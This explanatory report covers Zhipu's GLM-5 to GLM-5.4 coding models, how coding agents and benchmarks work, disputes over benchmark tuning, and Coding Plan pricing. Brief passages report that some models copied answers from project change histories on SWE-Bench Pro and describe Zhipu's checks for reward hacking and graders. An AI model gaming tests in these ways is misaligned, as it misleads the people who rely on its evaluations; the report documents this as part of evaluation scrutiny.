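# GLM-5.4: its coding performance and its release through Zhipu's Coding Plan

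## Zhipu, coding agents and how they are tested

GLM-5.4 is a large language model from the Chinese company Zhipu for programming and other work on a computer. It has about 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Zhipu released it to subscribers of its GLM Coding Plan on 23 November 2026 and to pay-per-use customers on 2 December.

Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. For years its main business was installing customised models for government bodies and large firms, and KrASIA's *Inside Z.ai's turnaround after falling behind in enterprise AI* traces the move into coding to trouble in that business. Early in 2025 the rival DeepSeek released a strong and very cheap model, and one Zhipu employee estimated that nearly 30% of customers switched. That May the company's leaders stopped building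 separate models for text, images and code and invested in one large model instead. Another employee recalled that coding had no special priority at first. It became the focus after GLM-4.5 came out in July 2025, because customers kept asking for help with software development.

Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives a reason that sounds more deliberate, which is that code either runs or fails and so provides the clear feedback that training needs. The two accounts are compatible, though the company's doesn't mention luck. The open platform and API grew from 15% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 86.5% a year later, but the company still lost about 2.1 billion yuan in those six months.

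### How a coding agent fixes a bug

A language model on its own can only read and produce text. To repair software, it needs a program that can open files and run commands. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines an agent as a loop that combines a model with tools, memory and feedback from its environment, and a harness as the software that manages this loop. Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Zhipu's ZCode are harnesses.

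Suppose an online shop rejects valid discount codes when customers type them in lowercase. The developer describes the fault in a sentence, and the harness sends that sentence to the model along with some instructions and a list of available tools. The model has none of the shop's code yet, so its first reply is a command to search the project for the word "discount". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back. The second reply is a command to open the file that checks the codes, and the third is an edit that converts whatever the customer typed to uppercase. The fourth runs the project's tests. One fails, and the error message points to the invoice page, which still relies on the code as typed. The model opens that file, edits it and runs the tests again. They pass, and the eighth reply is a short report to the developer. Anthropic's *How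 Claude Code works* sorts such steps into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

The repair took eight requests to the model, and each request included the whole history of the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same growth in its own harness, where a single user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Tokens are the units of text a model processes, and are often shorter than a word. If the opening prompt holds *p* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then *n* requests contain *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. With an opening prompt of 10,000 tokens and 3,000 more at each step, eight requests contain 164,000 tokens. Eighty requests contain about 10.3 million, roughly sixty times as many. Providers can store the repeated part and charge less for it, but they can do little about the context window,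 the most text a model can take into account at once. The eightieth prompt in this example would hold 247,000 tokens, and if that exceeds the window, the harness has to shorten the history and risk losing something useful.

Real tasks reach these sizes. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software jobs, attempts used 27.2 million tokens on average and 877 million at most. Models that solve similar numbers of problems can also differ widely in how many tokens they use. The Terminal-Bench team found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4% of its version 3.0 tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 33.8%, but Sol used about half the tokens and cost about 40% less. Such a difference affects how much work a developer on a flat-fee plan with a usage quota can do in a week.

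### Size, and three ways to get at a model

GLM-5, the February 2026 model that began the current line, has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them to produce each token. Its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), by a team from Zhipu and Tsinghua, describes a mixture-of-experts design. Many of the layers in such a design contain a large number of parallel blocks called experts, of which GLM-5 has 256. A small routing component picks a few experts for each token, whereas an ordinary network uses every parameter for every token.

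The computing work per token is therefore close to that of a model one-eighteenth the size. But the operator has to keep all 744 billion parameters in memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. That takes 744 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. GLM-4.5 had 355 billion parameters, with 32 billion active, so Zhipu doubled the number of parameters while increasing the work per token by only a quarter.

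Few developers own hardware on that scale, so most rent access. An API lets a customer's software send requests to the model, and the customer pays for each token sent and received. With a subscription such as the GLM Coding Plan, a developer pays a flat fee to use the models inside coding tools until a quota runs out. Zhipu also released GLM-5 with open weights, meaning that it published the model's parameters. Anyone with the necessary hardware can run the model, change it or sell access to it, and Zhipu cannot withdraw the published weights.

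The release route affects how easily outsiders can test a model, as well as its price. Outside testers run hundreds of tasks under settings they choose, so they want either an API or the weights. For example, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis takes its token counts and costs from each model's API provider, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A plan with a quota, meant for use inside coding tools, is poorly suited to this kind of testing.

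### What the benchmarks measure

Most coding scores are pass@1, the share of individual attempts that succeed. Testers often run the full set of tasks several times and average the results, which makes the score more stable but still counts each attempt separately. Under pass@4, a task counts as solved if any one of four attempts succeeds. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt would score 50% on pass@1 and 94% on pass@4.

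*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) draws 1,865 tasks from the histories of 41 software projects. The model receives a project as it stood before a past change, with a description of the bug or missing feature, a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions it should write. It must then produce a patch, which counts only if it passes tests that failed before the change and breaks none that already passed. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Published scores usually refer to the 731 public tasks.

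SWE-Bench Pro has since lost much of its standing. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew its support in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the public tasks. Software agents, with a final check by a researcher, marked 200 tasks as broken, and experienced engineers marked 249, roughly 30% either way. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, so correct work fails. Others check too little and let unfinished work through. The best models had by then reached 80.3%, higher than expected if every broken task were impossible, so the faults probably raise scores as well as lower them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' change histories.

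Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. The agent gets a command-line task in software engineering, security, data science or machine learning, and a set of tests checks the result. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, corrects the set of 89 tasks in version 2.0. Version 3.0 is nearly a new benchmark, with 74 harder tasks in seven domains. A score means little without its version number, since Fable 5 scores 83.8% on version 2.1 but 33.8% on version 3.0, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 78.9% and 21.1%.

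DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 long software tasks set in 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages. People wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. The agent cannot see the tests, which check how the finished program behaves, regardless of its internal structure. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, grading since version 1.1 takes place in a clean copy of the environment, so changes the agent made to its own environment cannot affect the grading. The research group Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, reports pass@1 over four full runs. Running out of time or overflowing the context window counts as failure. Each task is worth about 0.9 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

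Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Coding, knowledge work, science and general ability each account for a quarter of the weight.

| Test | What the model has to do | How it earns points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 132 changes to open-source projects | Tests and a checklist; zero if an essential check fails | 15% |
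| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 66 jobs at a command line | Every test must pass | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work) | 91 tasks from long business projects | Checklist, and comparison with other models' work | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA (knowledge work) | 657 workflows in simulated business software | Share of goals met; zero for breaking a safeguard | 5% |
| GDP.pdf (knowledge work) | 100 questions on long professional documents | Every criterion must hold | 5% |
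| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (science) | 70 research jobs at a command line | Every test must pass | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (science) | 40 research problems in physics | Correct result | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (general) | 3,000 factual questions | Correct answers, and few invented ones | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond (general) | 1,000 expert-level questions | Correct answer | 10% |

FrontierCode comes closest to a working programmer's standard because it aims to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. The index as a whole is a rough measure of a coding model, because a ten-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 raises the index by one point, and a model can climb several places by making up fewer facts.

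### Why scores from different set-ups do not compare

A coding score depends on both the model and the harness it runs in. Deng and colleagues tried a second harness, but it struggled with edits across several files and produced low scores, so they reported results from the first. On the Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol runs in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Customers would use the models this way, but the results don't show how much of a score is due to the harness. Artificial Analysis and the DeepSWE leaderboard instead run every model in the same bare harness, which is mini-swe-agent for Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, and one of Artificial Analysis's own for FrontierCode. This makes comparisons between models fairer, though it may understate the ability of a model whose maker trained it with richer tools.

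The effort level, a setting for how long a model reasons before it answers, also affects results. GPT-5 solved 15.7% of SWE-Bench Pro's private commercial tasks at high effort and 14.9% at medium, a small difference. DeepSWE lists every effort level as a separate entry, which is useful because cost and running time change along with the score. Limits on the number of steps vary as well, from 50 in the original SWE-Bench Pro runs to 500 in Artificial Analysis' runs of Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis and the company Surge AI use the same 100 GDP.pdf tasks but different judging models and different ways of supplying the documents, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

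Benchmarks also change while keeping the same name. The revision notes from Terminal-Bench (2026) list repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some had stopped working because outside software had changed, others gave the agent too little time or memory, and in one the instructions specified one database language while the tests expected another. The repairs alone raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 12.1%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 later dropped eight of the version 3.0 tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. The Intelligence Index has changed even more. None of the ten component tests in version 4.0, which was in use when GLM-5 appeared in February, remains in its old form. A rise in scores between February and December may therefore be due entirely to changes in the tests.

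Who runs the test also matters. A company that tests its own model chooses the tasks, the harness, the settings for rival models and which results to publish. *GLM-5* includes scores from CC-Bench-V2, Zhipu's internal suite, alongside those from public benchmarks. Such internal scores can be honest and still favor the company's model. They are most useful for comparing two of a company's models under the same conditions, and least useful for ranking them against competitors. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) welcomed new results on an older coding benchmark because the labs had not reported them themselves.

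Public benchmarks also have some ties to the companies. Zhipu's corrections contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Terminal-Bench acknowledges that Zhipu, OpenAI, Anthropic and others helped pay for the version 4.0 leaderboard runs. Neither fact suggests that anyone skewed the results, since the repairs are public and Anthropic's model gained the most from version 2.1.

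## Coding scores from GLM-5 to GLM-5.3, February to August 2026

Zhipu released four flagship models of nearly the same size between February and August 2026, and each scored higher on most coding tests than the one before. Outside testers measured several of the same things as Zhipu. Comparing the two sets of results shows how far to trust the company's figures, which matters for GLM-5.4 because it still has few outside results.

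### GLM-5, February

The technical report *GLM-5* presents the first of these models as a move from "vibe coding", where a person prompts a model for code, to "agentic engineering", where agents plan, write and revise the code themselves. Such work produces long histories of files and command output, which take a lot of computing to process. In an ordinary transformer, the network behind most language models, every token draws on all the tokens before it through a mechanism called attention, so the computing work grows with the square of the length. GLM-5 uses a method from DeepSeek called sparse attention, in which a small component, the indexer, scores the earlier tokens for relevance and attention uses only the top 2,048. In a history of 200,000 tokens, that is about 1%. Zhipu puts the saving in computing at 1.5 to 2 times for long sequences. This is much smaller than the reduction in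 tokens, partly because the indexer still has to go through all of them.

Zhipu also changed how it trains the model on coding tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and training makes the behavior in the better attempts more likely. For agent tasks, GLM-5's method compares each attempt's score with the group's average score. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts to fix a bug pass the tests, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so tasks have to be difficult but still solvable.

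Some attempts can take far longer than others, and chips sit idle if training waits for the slowest. Zhipu therefore runs attempts and training asynchronously on separate sets of chips, so neither waits for the other. But the model may change several times during an attempt, and training would then reward or punish choices that the current model would no longer make. To limit this, Zhipu discards attempts that began too many versions ago and ignores individual tokens whose probability has shifted too far since the model produced them.

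Zhipu created exercises by turning past bug reports and their fixes into more than 10,000 software environments, from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. Each environment has the same kinds of tests as SWE-Bench Pro. Zhipu also had language models write thousands of command-line tasks in the Harbor format, which Terminal-Bench uses too. The exercises are therefore quite similar to the two best-known families of coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

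Zhipu reported that GLM-5 scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of real bug fixes, up from 73.8% for GLM-4.7. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%. GLM-5 improved more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it scored 56.2%, compared with 41.0% for GLM-4.7 and 59.3% for Opus 4.5. It also scored 50 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, eight points above GLM-4.7 and higher than any earlier model with open weights.

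GLM-5 still fell short in parts of CC-Bench-V2, Zhipu's internal benchmark. In one part, the agent makes a chain of related changes to the same project, so an early mistake can break later steps. GLM-5 solved 52.3% of these tasks and Opus 4.5 solved 61.6%. In another part, models built web pages and apps from lists of requirements, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked through the results to check them. GLM-5 met 71% to 77% of the individual requirements, close to Opus 4.5. But it met every requirement in only 33% to 39% of the projects, depending on the web framework, compared with 40% to 52% for Opus.

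The least flattering result came from SWE-rebench, which continually collects new bug fixes from GitHub so that models are unlikely to have trained on them. On the January 2026 tasks, GLM-5 solved 42.1% and GLM-4.7 solved 41.3%, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. GLM-4.7 led on pass@5, 56.3% to 50.0%. These results provide almost no evidence that GLM-5 improved on GLM-4.7. The paper *GLM-5* cites them as evidence that the model generalizes to new problems, and the model did come within two points of Opus 4.5, but the newer Opus 4.6 had already reached 52.9%.

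Developers had a better impression of the model. Before the announcement, Zhipu put it on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models, under the name Pony Alpha. By the company's preliminary count, a quarter of the users who guessed its origin thought it was a new Claude model, and a little under half of them guessed correctly.

### GLM-5.1, April

GLM-5.1 kept the size of GLM-5 and its 200,000-token context window. According to Zhipu's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, earlier models made quick gains with familiar techniques and then stalled, however much time they had, while GLM-5.1 kept improving its work over hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls. In one demonstration described by The Decoder, Zhipu asked the model to build a Linux desktop as a web application, with no starter code. After each round the model reviewed the result and identified what was missing.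 After eight hours the desktop had a file browser, a terminal, a text editor and some games. Zhipu chose the task and judged the outcome, so the demonstration shows that such a run is possible but not how often it succeeds.

The headline score was 58.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, above GPT-5.4 at 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.3%. The 0.7-point lead over GPT-5.4 amounts to about five of the 731 public tasks. On the same day, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 77.8% but was not available to the public.

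A month later the near tie with GPT-5.4 looked doubtful too. Datacurve's *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents* gave GLM-5.1 18% (±4 points) and GPT-5.4 56% (±5 points). DeepSWE's prompts are about half as long as those of SWE-Bench Pro, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code. One task is to extend an existing library with functions for comparing, patching and merging XML documents. VentureBeat noted that the leading Western models had scored within a narrow band on SWE-Bench Pro but spread widely on DeepSWE. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell behind, scoring 10%.

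### GLM-5.2, June

Zhipu gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its Coding Plan on 13 June and published the weights three days later, as Willison noted in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). The context window grew from 200,000 tokens to a million. The indexer requires a lot of computation at that length, so Zhipu made each group of four sparse-attention layers share one. Zhipu reports that this cut computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a million tokens. Users could also choose between two effort levels, high and max.

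Zhipu reported that GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 62.0% for GLM-5.1 and four points below Claude Opus 4.8. SWE-Bench Pro rose less, from 58.4% to 62.1%. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 78% in the firm's own runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, 16 points above GLM-5.1. Zhipu's figure was therefore a little high, but the improvement was real. GLM-5.2 also scored 51 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, 11 points above GLM-5.1 and seven above the next open models, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

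GLM-5.2 again ranked lower on DeepSWE. It scored 44% on the leaderboard of 20 June, which theanonymousone (2026) shared on Hacker News in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*. Claude Fable 5 scored 70%, GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Opus 4.8 scored 59%. GPT-5.4, which GLM-5.1 had narrowly beaten on SWE-Bench Pro in April, was also ahead with 52%.

Some of the rise from 18% to 44% in about a month may not reflect better programming. Datacurve moved from version 1 to version 1.1 of the benchmark between the two scores, but that can't explain most of the rise, because four of the five models scored on both versions moved by four points or fewer, and the other by nine. The larger context window probably explains some of it. The later GLM-5.3 peaked at 155,000 tokens in an average attempt, so GLM-5.1, with a limit of 200,000, probably ran out of room on some tasks.

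The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, also tested GLM-5.2 on its own software-engineering benchmark, created to rule out prior training on the tasks. It found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, GLM-5.2 scored almost five points higher than Opus 4.6.

### GLM-5.3, August

GLM-5.3 came out on 14 August with the same base model as GLM-5.2. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu attributes every gain to post-training, which is further training on examples and tasks after a model has learned from a vast body of text. The newsletter The Batch described the method in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu used more environments, with greater variety, and designed the coding tasks to resemble long stretches of real work. In one task, the model had to find out why a machine-learning pipeline was slow, speed it up and prove that the output had not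 suffered. Zhipu also began training on attempts one at a time instead of waiting for a batch, and split the records of very long attempts into compacted segments so that the model could learn from them too.

Zhipu needed more environments than its developers could build, so it had agents build them, along with some of the reward signals. A faulty grader can reinforce bad behavior in the model, so Zhipu built each grader without showing it the reference solution and used its verdicts only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. The company also looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to earn the reward without properly doing the task.

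The reported gains were large on difficult tests. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, the score rose from 4.6% to 28.3%, or from about three of the 74 tasks to about 21. That put GLM-5.3 above Opus 4.8, at 21.1%, but below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 33.7% and 34.6%. Zhipu's figures for these rivals are within 0.2 points of the public leaderboard, so it did not understate their scores to make its own model look better. DeepSWE v1.1 rose from 46.2% to 66.9%, and SWE-Marathon from 19.4% to 42.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.3 scored 88.2%, and Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Fable 5 and Sol were all within a point of that, so the test barely distinguished these models.

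Zhipu particularly emphasized its private Code Bench, which scores coding tasks on completion and on the accuracy of each step. GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.4% for GLM-5.2, and used fewer tokens. Opus 4.8 completed 29.5% and Fable 5 completed 39.5%. The models rank in the same order on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which is mildly reassuring, but outsiders cannot check Code Bench's tasks or grading.

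The model card also describes test conditions that affect some of the public benchmarks. In one SWE-Marathon task, Zhipu removed automatic checks against cheating that it considered too strict and had a language model inspect the solutions instead. For DeepSWE, it allowed GLM-5.3 six hours per task. GLM-5.2's card, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, lists a two-hour limit, so part of the improvement could come from the extra time.

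The public DeepSWE leaderboard removes most of that doubt. Together AI's *GLM-5.3 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE* (2026) analyzed the published records of 452 attempts by each model, four per task. GLM-5.3 solved 69.0%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, and Sol solved 72.7%. GLM-5.3 took 35 minutes on average, far less than either time limit. Zhipu's figure was two points lower than the leaderboard's for GLM-5.3 and two points higher for GLM-5.2, so if anything the company understated the improvement, which was 21 points by its own count and 25 by Datacurve's.

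In the same records, Sol was more dependable, solving 61 tasks on all four attempts against 48 for GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 solved slightly more tasks at least once, 87.6% to 85.8%, and when it failed, it was less likely to break something that had worked before. It did better than Sol in JavaScript and Rust and worse in Python. Its weakest area was getting software to follow an exact communication protocol, where it solved 44% of tasks and Sol solved 59%. Together AI recommends that developers try GLM-5.3 first and turn to Sol when the tests fail. The company sells access to open models, so it has an interest in this advice, which also only works for developers who have good tests.

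KrASIA reported that FrontierSWE, an outside benchmark of difficult software projects, ranked Fable 5 first, GLM-5.3 second and GLM-5.2 fifth. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, level with Kimi K3 and seven points above GLM-5.2, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. The index has since changed, and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* now lists the model at 32.

The training also improved GLM-5.3's ability to attack software, and this ability grew faster than Zhipu had expected. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit hardened programs, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, still below Sol's 76.5%. Because of this improvement, Zhipu held back the weights for about two weeks of safety testing.

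### Tuning to the tests

The table lists the main scores, which are all percentages except those for the Intelligence Index. A dash means no score is given here.

| Test | Tested by | GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Zhipu | – | 58.4 | 62.1 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Zhipu | – | 62.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Artificial Analysis | – | 62 | 78 | – |
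| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Zhipu | – | – | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE v1 | Datacurve | – | 18 | – | – |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Zhipu | – | – | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Datacurve | – | – | 44 | 69 |
| Code Bench | Zhipu | – | – | 23.4 | 34.5 |
| Intelligence Index v4.0 | Artificial Analysis | 50 | – | – | – |
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | Artificial Analysis | – | 40 | 51 | – |
| Intelligence Index, August | Artificial Analysis | – | – | 53 | 60 |

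A model's benchmark scores can improve more than its everyday work if answers get into the training data or the model practices on exercises that closely resemble the test. Zhipu's methods make both possible. GLM-5 learned from roughly 10 million pairs of bug reports and code changes in public projects, the kind of material SWE-Bench Pro draws its tasks from, and then practiced on exercises built in much the same way. This is legitimate training, and it helps a model fix other bugs. But it could explain why, in the first half of the year, Zhipu's models nearly matched Western ones on familiar benchmarks and fell well behind on unfamiliar ones. SWE-rebench, the first DeepSWE results and CAISI's test all fit this pattern, as does Terminal-Bench, where GLM-5.2 was four points behind Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 but solved less than a quarter as many tasks on version 3.0.

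Part of this may simply be because the unfamiliar tests were also harder. Small weaknesses matter more on long tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 was easy enough that they didn't show. CAISI's result is harder to explain by difficulty, because it reversed the order of two models.

GLM-5.3's 25-point gain on DeepSWE is the best evidence that its coding ability really improved. The leaderboard runs did not depend on Zhipu's harness or grading, so Zhipu could not have inflated the gain in its own reporting. Memorized answers are also an unlikely cause, given how Datacurve made the tasks. Practice on similar tasks may explain part of the gain, since DeepSWE appeared in May and Zhipu had almost three months to study its format. The move from fifth to second on FrontierSWE and the seven-point gain on an index that mostly measures other things make it less likely that practice explains all of it.

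The accusation that Zhipu tuned its models for the benchmarks therefore weakens its spring claims of near parity with Western models more than its claim of progress over the summer. Running GLM-5.3 on CAISI's benchmark would be a better test than any of the results so far, because Zhipu could not have prepared for that benchmark.

### The cost in tokens

Some of the progress came from having the model write more before answering. Artificial Analysis counted 26,000 output tokens per index task for GLM-5.1 and 43,000 for GLM-5.2, of which 37,000 were reasoning. The price per token did not change, so the longer outputs raised the average cost of a task from about $0.25 to $0.46. Kimi K2.6 used 35,000 tokens and MiniMax-M3 used 24,000, though both scored lower.

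On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 69% of attempts, up from 44% for GLM-5.2, while output per attempt barely changed, from 78,000 tokens to 80,000. Dividing output per attempt by success rate gives about 116,000 tokens per success for GLM-5.3 and 177,000 for GLM-5.2. Sol used about 83,000 per success. Fable 5 used the most per attempt of the four models, 119,000 tokens on the June leaderboard, and each attempt cost $21.63, compared with $3.99 for GLM-5.3.

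Input tokens also add up, because each step sends the history again. GLM-5.3 took 124 steps per attempt and Sol took 61, although Sol's history grew somewhat longer, peaking at an average of 187,000 tokens. If the history grows at a steady rate, GLM-5.3 uses roughly 9.6 million input tokens per attempt and Sol 5.7 million. GLM-5.3 still cost less than half as much as Sol on DeepSWE because its tokens are much cheaper, but it took almost twice as long. Artificial Analysis found that setting GLM-5.3 to low effort cut its total output on the current Intelligence Index from 135 million tokens to 63 million, but also lowered its score from 32 to 23.

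## The Coding Plan subscription before GLM-5.4

Zhipu launched the GLM Coding Plan in 2025, after GLM-4.5 had become popular with programmers. It had three tiers, Lite, Pro and Max, with increasing usage limits. Lite cost customers abroad $9 a quarter, or $3 a month, according to the blogger PG (2026). gfish-home's *Claude Alternative Alert* (2026), a blog post from 1 January, gives the price in China as 20 yuan a month and recommends the plan as offering three times the usage of Anthropic's Claude Pro at a seventh of the cost.

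Zhipu did not have enough computing power to meet demand. After GLM-4.7 came out, some requests failed because too many were running at once, and replies slowed at busy times. From 23 January, the company therefore cut daily sales of new subscriptions by 80%, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot! KNOWLEDGE ATLAS AI is in urgent need* (2026). New customers had to compete for a limited number of places at 10:00 each morning. The restriction was still in force in late July, according to 天天时讯广角's comparison of Chinese coding subscriptions, *2026国内AI编程订阅横评* (2026).

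Zhipu also raised its Coding Plan prices by at least 30% on 12 February, though not for existing subscribers, according to *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (Li and Cash, Reuters, 2026). It ended its discounts on first purchases the same month.

### Three versions and their prices

The original plan, which Zhipu now calls V1, had no weekly limit. Zhipu stopped renewing V1 subscriptions on 30 April 2026 and gave the affected subscribers a temporary 50% discount and two free months of V2, which has a weekly limit. On 30 July Zhipu replaced V2 for new customers with V3, which charges for tokens in units called credits. According to the company's *Plan Update Announcement* (2026), V2 subscribers can keep renewing on the old terms. Two people on the Pro plan may therefore have the same models but quite different prices and quotas.

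The table lists monthly prices without any discount for paying quarterly or yearly, except for the $3 offer. A dash means no price is given here.

| Date | Where | Lite | Pro | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | China | 20 yuan | – | – |
| Until about 11 February 2026 | Abroad | $3 | – | – |
| 20 March 2026 | Abroad | $10 | $30 | $80 |
| April 2026 | Abroad | $18 | – | – |
| July 2026 (V2) | Abroad | $18 | $72 | $160 |
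| July 2026 (V2) | China | 49 yuan | 149 yuan | 469 yuan |
| August 2026 (V3) | Abroad | $18 | – | $168 |
| September 2026 (V3) | China | 118 yuan | 538 yuan | 1,078 yuan |

The yuan prices for V2 come from Zhipu's notice to existing customers, *老用户权益说明* (2026), and those for V3 come from 金融界's report on the company's new online shop, *智谱入驻天猫卖Token，Pro档月费涨至538元，为原价3.6倍* (2026). The dollar prices for March and July come from two less authoritative websites, VibeCodeHQ and HyScaler's *GLM’s Coding Plan*.

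Chinese media gave the last increase a lot of attention. *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions* (Ma, 2026), in the Global Times, noted that Pro now cost more than 3.6 times as much as before. But Zhipu had been charging much less in China than abroad. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, a Chinese customer paid around $7 for Lite in July, while a foreign customer paid $18. The new Chinese prices are roughly $18, $80 and $160, so the increase mostly ended a domestic discount.

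In March, only the Pro and Max tiers included GLM-5, while Lite had GLM-4.7. By late July every tier had GLM-5.2, and since August every tier has had GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Zhipu now sends requests for GLM-5.1 or GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

Companies can buy a team plan of at least two seats. A standard seat costs 598 yuan a month and includes slightly more credits than Pro. Administrators can see how much each member uses. By default, Zhipu does not train its models on a team's code or prompts.

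### What uses up the quota

V2 limits the number of prompts, meaning questions or instructions from the developer. Lite allows about 80 every five hours and 400 a week, Pro allows 400 and 2,000, and Max allows 1,600 and 8,000. At peak hours (14:00 to 18:00 Chinese time, Monday to Friday), the flagship model uses up the quota three times as fast, so a Lite subscriber who uses it only at those hours gets about 27 prompts per five hours.

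Prompts are an awkward unit for measuring a coding agent's usage because the work per prompt varies. Zhipu assumes in its estimates that each prompt leads to 15 to 20 requests to the model, but GLM-5.3 needed an average of 124 steps for one DeepSWE task. A one-sentence prompt could therefore create as much work as six to eight of Zhipu's typical prompts. The company describes the V2 figures as estimates that vary with the project.

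V3 measures the work itself. Zhipu's documentation page *Overview* gives the formula for GLM-5.3:

credits = (6.9 × new input tokens + 1.7 × cached input tokens + 24 × output tokens) / 10,000

Cached input is the stored history that an agent resends at every step. An output token uses as many credits as 14 cached tokens, but cached tokens usually use more credits in total. GLM-5.3-Flash uses a third as many credits as GLM-5.3. Outside peak hours, both models use half their normal credits.

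| Credits available | Lite | Pro | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| In any five hours | 2,000 | 12,000 | 28,000 |
| In a week | 10,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 |

Credits in the five-hour quota return five hours after the subscriber uses them. The weekly quota refills every seven days from the start of the subscription. As in V2, the weekly limit is five times the five-hour limit, so a subscriber who keeps several agents busy can use up a week's credits in about a day. Without a weekly limit, someone running agents around the clock could use the full five-hour quota 33 times in a week. The weekly limit matters most to people who automate their work, and much less to people who type instructions during office hours.

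How much work a subscriber gets from the plan also depends on location. The peak-rate hours fall before dawn in New York and on weekday mornings in much of Europe, but they take up most of the working afternoon in China. An American subscriber can therefore get twice as much work from the same plan as a Chinese subscriber who works mainly in the afternoon.

Individual subscribers who run out of credits have to wait, since Zhipu does not switch to charging them by the token. Team administrators can allow extra use, which Zhipu has offered at 10% below its API prices.

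### Connecting a tool, and the terms

To use the plan with Claude Code, a subscriber changes two settings: the address the program sends requests to and the key that identifies the customer. Claude Code is designed to work with Anthropic's models, so Zhipu provides an address that accepts requests in Anthropic's format. OpenCode and most other tools use a second address reserved for the plan. If a subscriber enters the ordinary API's address by mistake, Zhipu may charge the account balance, or reject the request because the balance is empty, even though the plan has credits left. ZCode, a free download, can use the same subscription.

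The plan works with more than 20 tools, and the terms forbid using it in any others. A company may not, for example, connect its own chatbot to an $18 subscription. Subscribers may not share an account. Zhipu can slow down or freeze an account that breaks these rules, and may ban it after more than three violations, though the subscriber can appeal. Zhipu gives no refunds, even to subscribers who have barely used the plan.

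Zhipu also limits how many requests a subscriber can run at once, but publishes no fixed number. The limit changes with available computing power, and higher tiers allow more simultaneous requests. The company recommends Lite for one project at a time, Pro for one or two, and Max for two or more. Subscribers can therefore get slow responses or refused requests while they still have plenty of credits.

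### A month of heavy use

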